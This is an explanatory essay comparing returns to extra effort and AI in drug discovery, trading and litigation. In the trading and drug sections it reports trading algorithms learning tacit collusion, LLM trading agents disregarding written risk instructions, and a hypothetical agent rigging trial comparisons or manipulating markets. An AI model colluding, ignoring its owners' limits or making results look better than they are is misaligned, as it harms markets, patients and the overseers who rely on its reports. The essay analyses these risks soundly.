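More papers don't necessarily mean better discoveries. If AI tripled the number of independent projects and the value of their results had a tail exponent of 1.5, the best result would be about twice as valuable. If the extra projects only repeated questions that other scientists were already studying, the best result would hardly improve, even though each scientist would publish more papers.

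## Drug discovery: more candidates or better tests?

In drug discovery, as in science, more projects don't necessarily bring more discoveries, because most candidates that look good in the laboratory fail in patients. A project usually starts with a target, such as a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists search for molecules that act on the target, improve the most promising ones and test a few in cells and animals. The company then tests the best candidate in people. Phase I trials mainly test safety and dose, Phase II trials provide early evidence of whether the drug works, and large Phase III trials measure how well it works. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug. Clinical development alone took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026).

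*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) calculates how many drugs passed each stage between 2014 and 2023. It uses 10,954 programmes from the data company Citeline, which counts each use of a drug against one disease as a separate programme.

| Stage | Share that pass | Programmes left, out of 1,000 entering Phase I |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
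| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 |

About one programme in 15 ends in approval. The rate ranges from 19.1% for blood diseases to 4.5% for respiratory diseases.

Failures account for much of the cost. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a successful drug cost $173 million on average between 2000 and 2018. The figure rises to $516 million with failures included, and to $879 million with the cost of tying up the money for years included as well. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* gives a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion for 38 drugs approved in 2019, so a few expensive drugs pull up the mean. Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* puts the 2025 average for 20 of the largest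 companies at $2.67 billion.

### A threshold followed by a heavy tail

Approval works like the standard in a bounded task. A drug that narrowly misses the standard earns nothing, and the regulator pays no bonus for a drug that passes easily. But revenue after approval varies widely. Grabowski, Vernon and DiMasi reported in 2002 that the top tenth of drugs launched in the early 1990s accounted for about half of the total value. Many approved drugs sell little, and only 49% of the 190 drugs in *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* made a list of the 3,000 top sellers in their first ten years.

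Deloitte expects the late-stage projects of the 20 companies it tracks to return 7.0% a year. Without the new obesity and diabetes drugs that imitate gut hormones such as GLP-1, the return would be 2.9%. About 9% of the projects account for about 70% of forecast peak sales, after allowing for the risk of failure. A pure power law with that concentration would have a tail exponent of about 1.2. These forecasts can change quickly. Obesity drugs made up 1% of the pipeline's forecast value in 2022 and 25% in 2025.

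A programme's expected revenue is its chance of approval multiplied by the average revenue of an approved drug. If one programme in 15 wins approval and the top tenth of approved drugs earn half the revenue, about one programme in 150 produces a drug in that top tenth. Much of the skew in drug revenue comes from differences in the number of patients, just as much of the skew in patent values comes from differences in company size. An obesity drug can earn far more than an equally effective drug for a rare disease.

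Being better than the alternatives matters more in a crowded market. Chancellor points out that so many companies copy one another's approaches to cancer that only the most distinctive drugs have good commercial prospects. A company in such a market has to beat its rivals as well as meet the regulator's standard, so its payoff depends partly on rank. The company gains from choosing the right disease, meeting the standard and beating the competition. The skew in sales doesn't show that each improvement in a molecule is worth more than the last.

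### Why more candidates did not bring more drugs

In 2012, Jack Scannell and three co-authors reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this pattern Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law of improving computer chips. Over the same period, the tools for finding candidates improved greatly. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite estimates that chemists became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year during the 1980s and 1990s. Testing a library of compounds against a protein also became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s.

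A common explanation is that companies found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley are sceptical, partly because people may underestimate how hard the old discoveries were. They also describe a "better than the Beatles" problem, in which old drugs stay on the market, so a new one is worth less even if it's no harder to find.

Their own hypothesis is that the average test's predictive validity, meaning its correlation with results in patients, falls even as testing gets cheaper. When a laboratory model of a disease predicts patients' responses well, it leads to good treatments, and researchers no longer need it. They then move on to diseases with worse models and keep using those models because they have nothing better.

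The decline in productivity has been uneven since 2012. *The endless frontier?* reports that fewer projects failed in 2010–2013 than in the previous decade, although the improvement in Phase III was not statistically significant. Scannell and Bosley attribute the rise in approvals that began around 2012 to better tests for rare diseases and cancers with simple genetic causes. But the estimated chance of approval for a drug entering Phase I fell from 10.4% in 2014 to 6.7% in Chancellor's update. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that recent gains in clinical productivity did not last, although companies launched 79 new substances worldwide in 2025.

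A falling success rate can be good news if companies are dropping weak drugs sooner. Chancellor attributes part of the decline in Phase I success rates to companies now looking for early signs of benefit, which saves them the cost of larger trials. But success rates have also fallen in Phase III, where failures are most expensive.

The failure rate is also a poor measure of how good the tests are. If companies respond to better tests by trying harder diseases, the tests can improve for decades while the failure rate stays the same. *Six decades of evidence* puts the rate at between about 80% and 91% since the 1960s and attributes about 77% of reported failures to biology. The paper replies to a critic who sees the failure rate largely as an economic equilibrium.

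### What a better test is worth

In Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate has a laboratory score Y and a true value R in patients. Both follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. The company advances every candidate whose score is at least y, and an advanced candidate succeeds if its true value is at least r. The share of advanced candidates that succeed is

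P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y).

Screening more candidates lets the company set a higher cutoff for advancing them. If it advances only one, that candidate is in the top 1% when it screens 100 and the top 0.1% when it screens 1,000.

Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased this share more than screening ten times as many candidates. In some cases, it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number of candidates screened. The table illustrates why with a simplified version of the model, in which 1% of all candidates would succeed in patients and the company advances only the one with the highest score. It gives the chance that this candidate succeeds.

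| Candidates screened | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 13% | 21% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 2.6% | 20% | 32% | 49% |
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 27% | 44% | 64% |

With 1,000 candidates, raising the correlation between test scores and true value from 0.4 to 0.5 helps slightly more than screening ten times as many. With 10,000 candidates, it helps as much as screening about 60 times as many. On average, the winner's true value is its score multiplied by the correlation, so the better test raises it by a quarter. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates raises the best score by only about a fifth, from 3.2 to 3.9 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.1, even screening a thousand times as many candidates hardly helps.

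Several weak tests don't easily replace a good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a company using a single test with a correlation of 0.9 must screen 14 candidates to find one true success. With two tests at 0.7 it must screen 33, and with three tests at 0.6 it must screen 70. A second test can even make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with results in patients.

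The model counts every success equally, so it leaves out the skew in sales. It also assumes a normal distribution, whose thin tails reduce the benefit of a wide search. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. Most importantly, the model doesn't include the cost of raising the correlation by 0.1. If that took twenty years, screening ten times as many candidates could still be the better investment. The correlation is also hard to measure, because nobody can give thousands of candidates to patients to see which tests were right. The model makes it plausible that tests have become less predictive over time, but doesn't confirm it.

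In a 2022 follow-up in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and six co-authors argued that companies neglect predictive validity, partly because they can't measure it until much later, when projects succeed or fail. The co-authors also discussed ways to evaluate and improve it.

### What AI has improved

By October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US FDA, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed, because its developer combined machine learning with physics-based simulations and there is no agreed standard for how much AI must be involved.

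AI has made early discovery faster. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Going from target to candidate took 18 months, compared with the usual three to four years, according to *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026). In a 71-patient Phase IIa trial, lung function improved more at higher doses. Insilico began dosing patients in a 320-patient Phase III trial in September 2026 and expects it to run until the end of 2029.

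Simulations also suggest large gains from computer screening. In *DrugGym*, a simulated project that could make only 200 molecules succeeded 7% of the time. When a model scored 20 molecules for every one the project made, the success rate rose to 73%. But success meant finding a suitable molecule, and the simulation did not include patients.

Results in patients are more mixed. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II, according to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*. The Phase I rate is well above Chancellor's 47%. The Phase II rate is also above his 28%, but ten drugs with a 28% chance each would do at least as well about 30% of the time. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that AI-assisted programmes at small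 companies succeeded 75% of the time in Phase I, but did no better in Phase II than those at similar companies without AI. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more favourable Phase II comparison, 45% against 29% for the whole industry, also from limited data.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the gap between the phases to what each one tests. Phase I mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which AI seems to predict well. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that AI doesn't yet predict reliably. The good Phase I results may also overstate AI's ability. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, argue that most AI projects work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

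A better prediction about patients saves more money than a better molecule. At Chancellor's rates, each approval takes an average of 15 programmes in Phase I, 7 in Phase II and 2 in Phase III. Raising the Phase I success rate to 75% cuts the number in Phase I to 9 but leaves the later phases unchanged. If the Phase II success rate rises to 45% instead, the number in Phase I falls to 9 and the number in Phase II falls to 4.

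Some start-ups now try to predict trial results directly. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that BioinvestGPT, which simulates patients, shared forecasts with Reuters before the results were known and got five of the first six right. It correctly predicted the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug that Novartis had expected to reach peak sales of $5 billion a year, but it also predicted success for a Novartis heart drug that failed. Coin tosses would get at least five of six right 11% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt was more sceptical at a conference in Shanghai in 2026, saying that "we don't have good computer models for patients", according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

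AI hasn't yet made drugs cheaper to develop across the industry. In Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns*, a spokesperson said that AI was probably one reason the cost per drug had risen.

### Does a maximizing agent add value?

An agent that never stops looking for better molecules would not shorten the trials. If discovery takes three and a half years and trials take ten, finishing discovery instantly would cut the time to market by only about a quarter. Similarly, if a person accounts for half the delay at Branwen's trading firm, speeding up everything else can at most halve the delay.

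Cheap computing makes a wide search worthwhile. Suppose a candidate's laboratory score has a correlation of 0.4 with its results in patients, and a success is worth $1 billion. Going from 10,000 candidates to 100,000 adds seven percentage points to the chance of success, so a company should pay up to about $770 for each extra candidate. Going from 100,000 to a million adds another seven points but takes ten times as many extra candidates, so each is worth only about $80. A limited agent can stop when the next candidate costs more than the value it adds, while an agent that kept raising the laboratory score would mostly find candidates that do better in the laboratory than in patients.

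An agent that maximized profit over the whole project would have more ways to succeed. It might choose patients who are more likely to respond, which can be good medicine, or compare the drug with a weak alternative, which makes the drug look better than it is. Regulators and doctors would catch some of this, but a company that relied on them to do so would risk legal trouble over a drug that had cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. The company can also judge the agent's work between stages of development and decide whether to continue.

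The search for better tests is the best case for a more open-ended agent, because nobody can list the steps in advance and an improvement of 0.1 could be worth more than a tenfold increase in screening. But Scannell and Bosley point out that a new molecule is easier to protect as intellectual property than a better model of a disease, so much of the gain from a better test may go to others. Spending on AI follows the same pattern. According to a McKinsey report cited by KSL, investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, concentrated in areas where the technology already works best, such as designing molecules, instead of in proving that drugs work in patients.

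## Trading: how long does an edge last?

A trader who forecasts a share price may learn from the profit the next day how good the forecast was, while a drug company may wait ten years to learn whether a candidate works. A good forecast is also easy to scale up. If a share is about to rise 4% more than the market, $1 million invested in it earns an extra $40,000 and $100 million earns an extra $4 million, from the same research. But a trader's own orders move the price, and other traders eventually find the same forecast. Without these limits, trading would seem to have a strongly convex payoff, and a trading firm would seem to have a strong reason to want an agent that never stops looking for profit.

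### Price impact

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, modelled a fund manager who expects to beat the market by a fraction φ on the first dollar invested. Costs grow faster than the fund, because larger trades move prices further and the manager's research has to cover more investments. If a fund of size q has costs of a·q², the manager adds

φ·q − a·q².

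When q dollars are invested, one more dollar adds φ − 2a·q to profit. That gain falls to zero at q = φ/(2a), where total profit is φ²/(4a). In the table, φ is 4% and investing $100 million costs 0.5% of the amount invested.

| Amount invested ($m) | Gain before costs ($m) | Cost ($m) | Net gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 400 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 600 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
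| 800 | 32 | 32 | 0 |

Even a manager who wants as much profit as possible stops investing at $400 million. Yet the payoff is convex in skill. If φ doubled to 8%, the manager would invest $800 million and add $32 million, four times as much, by earning twice as much per dollar on twice as many dollars. If the cost per dollar rose with the square root of the amount, a common rule of thumb for price impact, doubling φ would multiply the profit by eight. So a trading firm can gain a lot from a better forecaster and still want to trade only a limited amount.

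Investors in Berk and Green's model add money to a fund with a good record until they expect no more from it than from an index fund. With a fixed fee of 1%, the manager in the table would attract $800 million, put half of it in the index and collect the whole $8 million in fees. Skill then makes the fund larger but doesn't improve investors' returns. Berk and Green chose values for the model that roughly matched how long American funds survive and how fast money follows good results. With these values, the average manager beats the market by 6.5% on the first dollar, although funds as a group don't beat it.

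That estimate depends heavily on the model. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green mishandle what happens when investment returns push a fund away from its best size. *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?* compares funds with nearly identical past returns but different Morningstar ratings, which bring in or drive away money. It reports little evidence that the extra money reduced returns. The comparison covers only the differences in size that a rating can cause, so it is weaker evidence about a fund that grows tenfold.

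### Imitation

Price impact gets worse when several firms have the same forecast. Suppose all their orders move the same price, and each firm invests the amount that is best for it given what the others invest. The table uses the same φ and costs as before.

| Firms with the forecast | Total invested ($m) | Profit of all firms ($m) | Profit per firm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
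| 2 | 533 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 667 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 727 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

One imitator cuts the first firm's profit by more than half, and nine imitators cut it by 97%. This competition has some benefit, because the price ends up closer to what the share is worth. One firm moves the price half of the way there, and ten firms move it 91%.

Traders call the gradual decline in a signal's profits alpha decay, where alpha is the return above the market's. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) measured it for 97 variables that published studies had found to predict share returns. For each variable, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares the variable predicted would do best and betting against the fifth it predicted would do worst. The average return was 0.58% a month over the period each original study covered. It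 was 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

McLean and Pontiff use the gap between the end of a study's data and its publication, which averaged 56 months, to separate overfitting from imitation. Researchers who try many variables will find some that worked only by chance, and these fail on new data whether or not anyone has read the study. Imitation mostly starts with publication, but some traders read drafts earlier. Overfitting therefore explains at most the 26% fall before publication, and imitation explains at least the further 32 percentage points after it. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares concerned, and returns fell further where the shares were cheap to trade, which also points to imitation.

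The returns didn't disappear altogether. Part of what remained may be payment for bearing risk, which publicity wouldn't remove. But because profit is convex in φ, it can fall by a larger percentage than φ does. With the costs in the first table, the best possible profit is proportional to the square of φ, so a 58% fall in φ would cut it by about 82%.

### Races between trading firms

Some trading profits go to the fastest firm instead of the best informed. When the price of a stock-index future jumps in Chicago, funds in New York that track the same index are briefly for sale at the old price. The first firm to buy them makes an almost certain profit, a practice called latency arbitrage. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) found that the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit per opportunity stayed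 about the same. Competition raised the speed a firm needed to win, whereas in McLean and Pontiff's data it shrank the returns.

A firm's reward in these races depends on its rank. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed orders that ordinary market data leave out. The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about 22% of trading volume. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange after a losing one, because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

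The average race was worth only about £2, and the trade lost money about a fifth of the time. Six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, though they extrapolate from one exchange in one autumn. Other investors pay for the races, because firms that post prices charge more to cover the risk that someone will trade against an outdated price.

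Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price. Suppose a firm offers shares at £10.00 and public news raises their value to £10.02. In today's markets, the fastest buyer gets them for £10.00. In a batch auction, the seller usually has time to withdraw the offer before the auction. If the offer is still there, the buyers who saw the news compete in the same auction and bid the price up to about £10.02. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than a rival has an advantage only when news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens 0.01% of the time.

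Batch auctions would remove most of the reward for being slightly faster, but a firm with a better forecast would still profit from it. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would make it 17% cheaper for investors to trade immediately. Even without this reform, the races create little demand for an ambitious AI agent. A program that must react within millionths of a second has no time to plan, so firms win with short programs, special hardware and faster links between cities.

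### Do language models have an edge?

Language models might help traders forecast better rather than react faster. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether headlines about 4,123 American companies were good or bad news for the share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended. Buying the shares with good news and betting against those with bad news earned 0.34% a day before costs. If the whole portfolio changed every day, each dollar bought and each dollar shorted would be traded twice, making four trades in all, so a trader who paid more than about 0.085% per trade would lose money. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs could have profited.

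They measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe investment divided by its volatility. Better models did better over the whole period, with a ratio of 2.97 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for GPT-3.5, while most of the simplest models lost money. But GPT-4's ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. According to i3-invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira thinks the basic strategy has probably stopped working.

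Lopez-Lira and Tang report what they call suggestive evidence that the strategy faded as more investors used language models. But OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, so the first fall came before most investors could have copied the strategy. That fall may reflect an unusually good first quarter, or traders who were using other methods to read the news.

Backtests, which run a strategy on past prices, can overstate the skill of a language model that saw those prices in training. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) and *When Agents Trade* (2025) therefore describe tests on live markets. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report two much larger live trials that their own laboratory ran. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026, at a fee of 2.3% per trade, and 16.2% ended with a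 profit.

In the second, which started in June 2026, agents traded mostly pretend money at live prices. In one week in August, 15% of the active agents made money, compared with 53% of a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange. By late July the agents had lost a total of $217,000, or $148,000 before fees, so fees explain only about a third of the losses. The simulation left out price impact, so it probably overstated the agents' performance.

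Barton and colleagues then had several leading models remake 416 decisions from the live trial, and found no statistically detectable difference in quality. Paying for a better model would therefore have brought no measurable benefit in this trial, though better models may still help with slower trading or in less noisy markets.

Profit is also a noisy measure of trading skill. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, who helped run the successful trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that the firm was right 50.75% of the time. A trader who won 50.75% of equal, even-money bets would need about 18,000 of them before her results were two standard errors above chance. A firm that tried many agents and kept the one with the highest profit over a few hundred trades would mostly be selecting for luck.

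### Algorithms that learn to hold back

The ten firms with the same forecast together made $2.6 million by investing $727 million. If they had agreed to invest only $400 million, they would have shared $8 million. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market to test whether trading algorithms could reach this kind of result without any agreement. Each algorithm learned by trial and error, with its own profit as its only objective. The algorithms learned to trade cautiously on their information, and earned more than they would have under competition.

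The algorithms colluded in two ways. In the first, where prices gave a clear picture of how others were trading, they traded cautiously until a large price move suggested that someone had traded aggressively. They then all traded aggressively for a while, which served as punishment, before becoming cautious again. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

Where prices were too noisy for this, a flaw in learning that they call "artificial stupidity" had a similar effect. If an algorithm traded aggressively and lost money through bad luck, it lowered its estimate of that strategy and rarely tried it again, so the estimate stayed too low. If good luck pushed the estimate too high, the algorithm kept using the strategy and soon corrected the error. Over time, the algorithms therefore became too cautious.

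Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that people can't collude without an agreement or intent. That is a fair criticism of the word "collusion", but it doesn't explain the extra profits in the simulations. A stronger objection is that the simulations used simple algorithms in an artificial market. The second kind of restraint also looks fragile in practice, because a firm whose algorithm learned without the flaw could profit by trading more aggressively than its rivals.

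### Limits that traders put on their own agents

Trading firms commonly cap how much a program can hold of any asset, how much it can lose in a day and how fast it can send orders. They also keep a kill switch, which cancels the program's orders and stops it from trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule in 2010 that requires brokers to block orders above preset limits, and European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch since 2018.

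Firms have their own reasons to want such limits. In August 2012, a faulty software update at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, which cost the firm over $400 million and nearly bankrupted it. Limits also protect against smaller errors, such as overestimating φ. In the first table, a cap of $300 million would reduce the net gain from $8 million to $7.5 million. If the true φ turned out to be 2% instead of 4%, the capped program would still make $1.5 million, while a program that invested $400 million would make nothing. Forecasts often turn out too optimistic, as McLean and Pontiff found, so the cap is worth the $0.5 million it gives up.

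A trader who can bet repeatedly has an even stronger reason to limit her stakes. Suppose she can stake any share of her money on an even-money bet that she wins 55% of the time. If she stakes everything on each of ten bets, she ends with 2.6 times her starting money on average, the highest average possible, but she has a 99.7% chance of ending with nothing. Staking 10% each time gives the fastest typical growth, about 0.5% per bet. If she stakes more than about 20%, her money typically shrinks. An agent that maximized expected profit without a limit would stake everything each time.

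How a firm imposes a limit also matters. In Barton and colleagues' second trial, owners could set their agents' risk and trading frequency and write instructions in plain language. The agents typically borrowed enough to hold positions worth five times their stake, however volatile the market was. Of 6,400 positions, the exchange forcibly closed 205 because losses had nearly used up the stake, and these made up 74% of gross losses. Most of the 205 belonged to trend-following agents set to the maximum trading frequency, which held only about 11% of all positions. The exchange forcibly closed none of the 411 positions held by trend-following agents with lower frequency settings.

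The designers had also told the agents to work out, before each trade, how far the price could move before the exchange would close the position. The agents that did so took positions as large as the other agents did, and the exchange closed 5.8% of their positions, compared with 1.2% of the other agents' positions. Barton and colleagues conclude that the software that places the orders should enforce limits, because written instructions didn't restrain the agents. They also calculate that automatically closing each position at a preset gain or loss would have earned 0.39 percentage points more per position than letting the agents decide when to sell.

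Trading therefore offers good evidence that firms can pursue a convex payoff through agents with strict limits. But a cap on positions doesn't change what an agent tries to achieve. Within the cap, it may still look for the most profitable trade available, including manipulation that its owner would forbid, so the firm needs other checks against that.

Each firm's limits also mainly protect that firm. If many agents hold the same assets, a price fall can trigger their loss limits together, and the resulting sales push the price down further. All 3,505 accounts in Barton and colleagues' first trial used the same language model. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within one hour, and on 3,878 occasions during the trial, at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. With only 12 tokens to choose from, some of this was bound to happen. But if large firms relied on the same few models,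 they could crowd into the same trades in much bigger markets, and no firm's own position limit would prevent it.

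## Litigation: does spending more win more?

A party to a lawsuit faces an opponent from the start, whereas a trading firm's profits erode gradually as other traders copy its forecast. A legal brief, the written argument that a party gives the judge, succeeds if it persuades the judge more than the other side's brief does, so the same brief can win against a weak opponent and lose against a strong one. The payoff to legal work is therefore largely a rank payoff, although the facts and the law usually give one side an advantage.

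### How much each side spends

Katz (1988), in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, models a trial in which each side pays for research that produces arguments. The plaintiff, who brings the case, wins if

P + M > D + u,

where P and D are the numbers of arguments the plaintiff and defendant make, M is the strength of the plaintiff's case before anyone does any research, and u is luck. An extra argument matters only if it tips the decision, which, as in Lazear and Rosen's tournament, is most likely in a close case.

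In Katz's worked example, arguments grow with the logarithm of spending. If the merits are even, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in Tullock's contest. If the merits are uneven, each side spends the stakes multiplied by its own chance of winning and by the other side's. The table applies this to a $1 million dispute.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Each side's spending |
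|---|---|
| 50% | $250,000 |
| 75% | $187,500 |
| 90% | $90,000 |

If legal work becomes cheaper for both sides in this example, they do more of it for the same money, as in Tullock's contest, and their chances of winning don't change.

Doubling the stakes in the example doubles the spending, but real spending probably rises more slowly. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites a 2017 survey in which patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost $500,000 per side. If costs grew in proportion to the stakes, a $100 million patent case would cost the two sides about $100 million in total, far more than such cases normally do. *Understanding the Costs of Litigation* lists the stakes as one of the main influences on lawyers' hours, along with how hard the parties fight, what they want and which court they are in.

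### Who pays the legal bills

Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers. Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' lawyers, which raises the stakes. *Comparative Analysis of Litigation Systems* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 2000) compares the two rules in a model where the side that presents the better case always wins. Two parties with equally strong claims dispute an asset, and each knows what the asset is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the other.

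Suppose each party's value v is equally likely to be anything between zero and $1 million. With v in millions, a party spends v²/2 under the American rule and (v²/2 − v³/3)/(1 − v)² under the English rule. The table's middle column covers a compromise in which the loser pays half of the winner's costs.

| Value to the party | American rule | Loser pays half | English rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $20,000 | $23,000 | $27,000 |
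| $500,000 | $125,000 | $185,000 | $333,000 |
| $800,000 | $320,000 | $652,000 | $3,733,000 |

A party that values the asset at $800,000 wins 80% of the time. When it wins under the English rule, its opponent pays both sides' legal costs, so extra spending looks cheap and the party spends far more than the asset is worth. The two parties' combined spending averages $333,000 under the American rule, $667,000 under the compromise, and is infinite on average under the full English rule.

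The average value of the asset to the winner is also $667,000, so under the compromise the parties gain nothing on average by going to trial. Baye and colleagues conclude that rules which make trials more expensive also discourage people from suing, so the total cost to society could rise or fall. They knew of no evidence comparing spending per trial under different rules. The extreme figures also depend on the loser repaying every cost, whereas English courts usually award only the costs they consider reasonable.

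### What a better lawyer buys

Comparing lawyers by their records is misleading, because good lawyers may attract strong cases. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, avoided this problem by studying 11,866 serious cases that a Las Vegas office assigned at random to its 76 public defenders. Lawyers with 11 years in the office obtained sentences 1.2 months (17%) shorter, on average, than those with one year. The rank of the lawyer's law school made no statistically significant difference.

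The size of the gap between the best and worst lawyers is less certain. Abrams and Yoon put the difference in expected sentence between defenders at the 10th and 90th percentiles of ability at 1.2 months in their introduction but 5.8 months in their results. If the larger figure comes from raw averages, much of it may be luck, because sentences vary so widely that equally skilled lawyers with about 156 cases each would show a gap of about 4.5 months by chance.

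Experience doesn't always help, either. *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) studies less serious charges in Travis County, Texas, where a rotating list assigns private lawyers to defendants who can't afford one. Having a lawyer at the 90th percentile rather than the 10th raised the chance of a dismissal by six percentage points, or 11%, but the better lawyers tended to be less experienced. The average lawyer there had 21 years of experience, so the study is less informative about what lawyers learn in their first few years. Better lawyers helped mainly in legally ambiguous cases, as Katz's model would predict.

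How the state provides lawyers can matter more than any of these differences. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied murder cases in Philadelphia, where one in five poor defendants was randomly assigned a public defender and the rest got court-appointed private lawyers. Public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19% and the chance of a life sentence by 62%. Shem-Tov, in *Make or Buy?*, compared co-defendants in San Francisco and found that public defenders reduced the chance of prison by 22%.

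These studies are good evidence that better representation changes results. But each compares defence lawyers facing the same kind of prosecution, so they don't show what would happen if both sides improved. They also don't establish that the payoff is convex, because none measures how much each further improvement adds.

### Legal work with and without a finishing line

Much legal work, such as drafting a will or a trademark application, has no opponent. These tasks are mostly bounded, because further polishing adds little once the document meets the legal requirements and reflects what the client wants.

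Negotiated contracts fall somewhere in between, since each side's lawyers try both to win better terms and to anticipate future disputes. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016, according to Curl and colleagues. The legal scholar John Coates, whom they cite, considers the extra length a useful response to new risks, while others argue that shorter German contracts work about as well.

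Raising the chance of winning a $1 billion lawsuit by one percentage point is worth $10 million, so a client will pay a great deal for a slightly better lawyer. Some partners at large American firms charge over $2,300 an hour. But each percentage point is worth the same $10 million, so the size of the case explains much of the reward, as company size does for chief executives. The parties still compete when a case settles, because the terms they will accept depend on how they expect a trial to go.

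### When both sides have AI

Curl and colleagues distinguish the documents that lawyers produce from the outcomes that clients want, such as a dismissed claim. AI makes documents cheaper, but if both sides produce more of them, it may not get either side a better outcome for less money. Lawyers who bill by the hour also have little reason to limit the work they do.

The main example is discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. A party can demand far more than it needs, or bury the useful pages among irrelevant ones. Either tactic can get that party a better settlement without improving anyone's arguments. If a request costs $1,000 to write and $50,000 to answer, the other side may be willing to pay almost $50,000 more to settle and avoid answering it.

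Digital search could have made discovery cheaper, but the number of documents grew too. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average spending on large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, or by about 40% after inflation. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence can't show how much digitization contributed. The companies may have faced bigger cases. Their argument about court rules is more convincing. American federal courts require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, so when each document costs less to review, a judge can reasonably allow a larger request.

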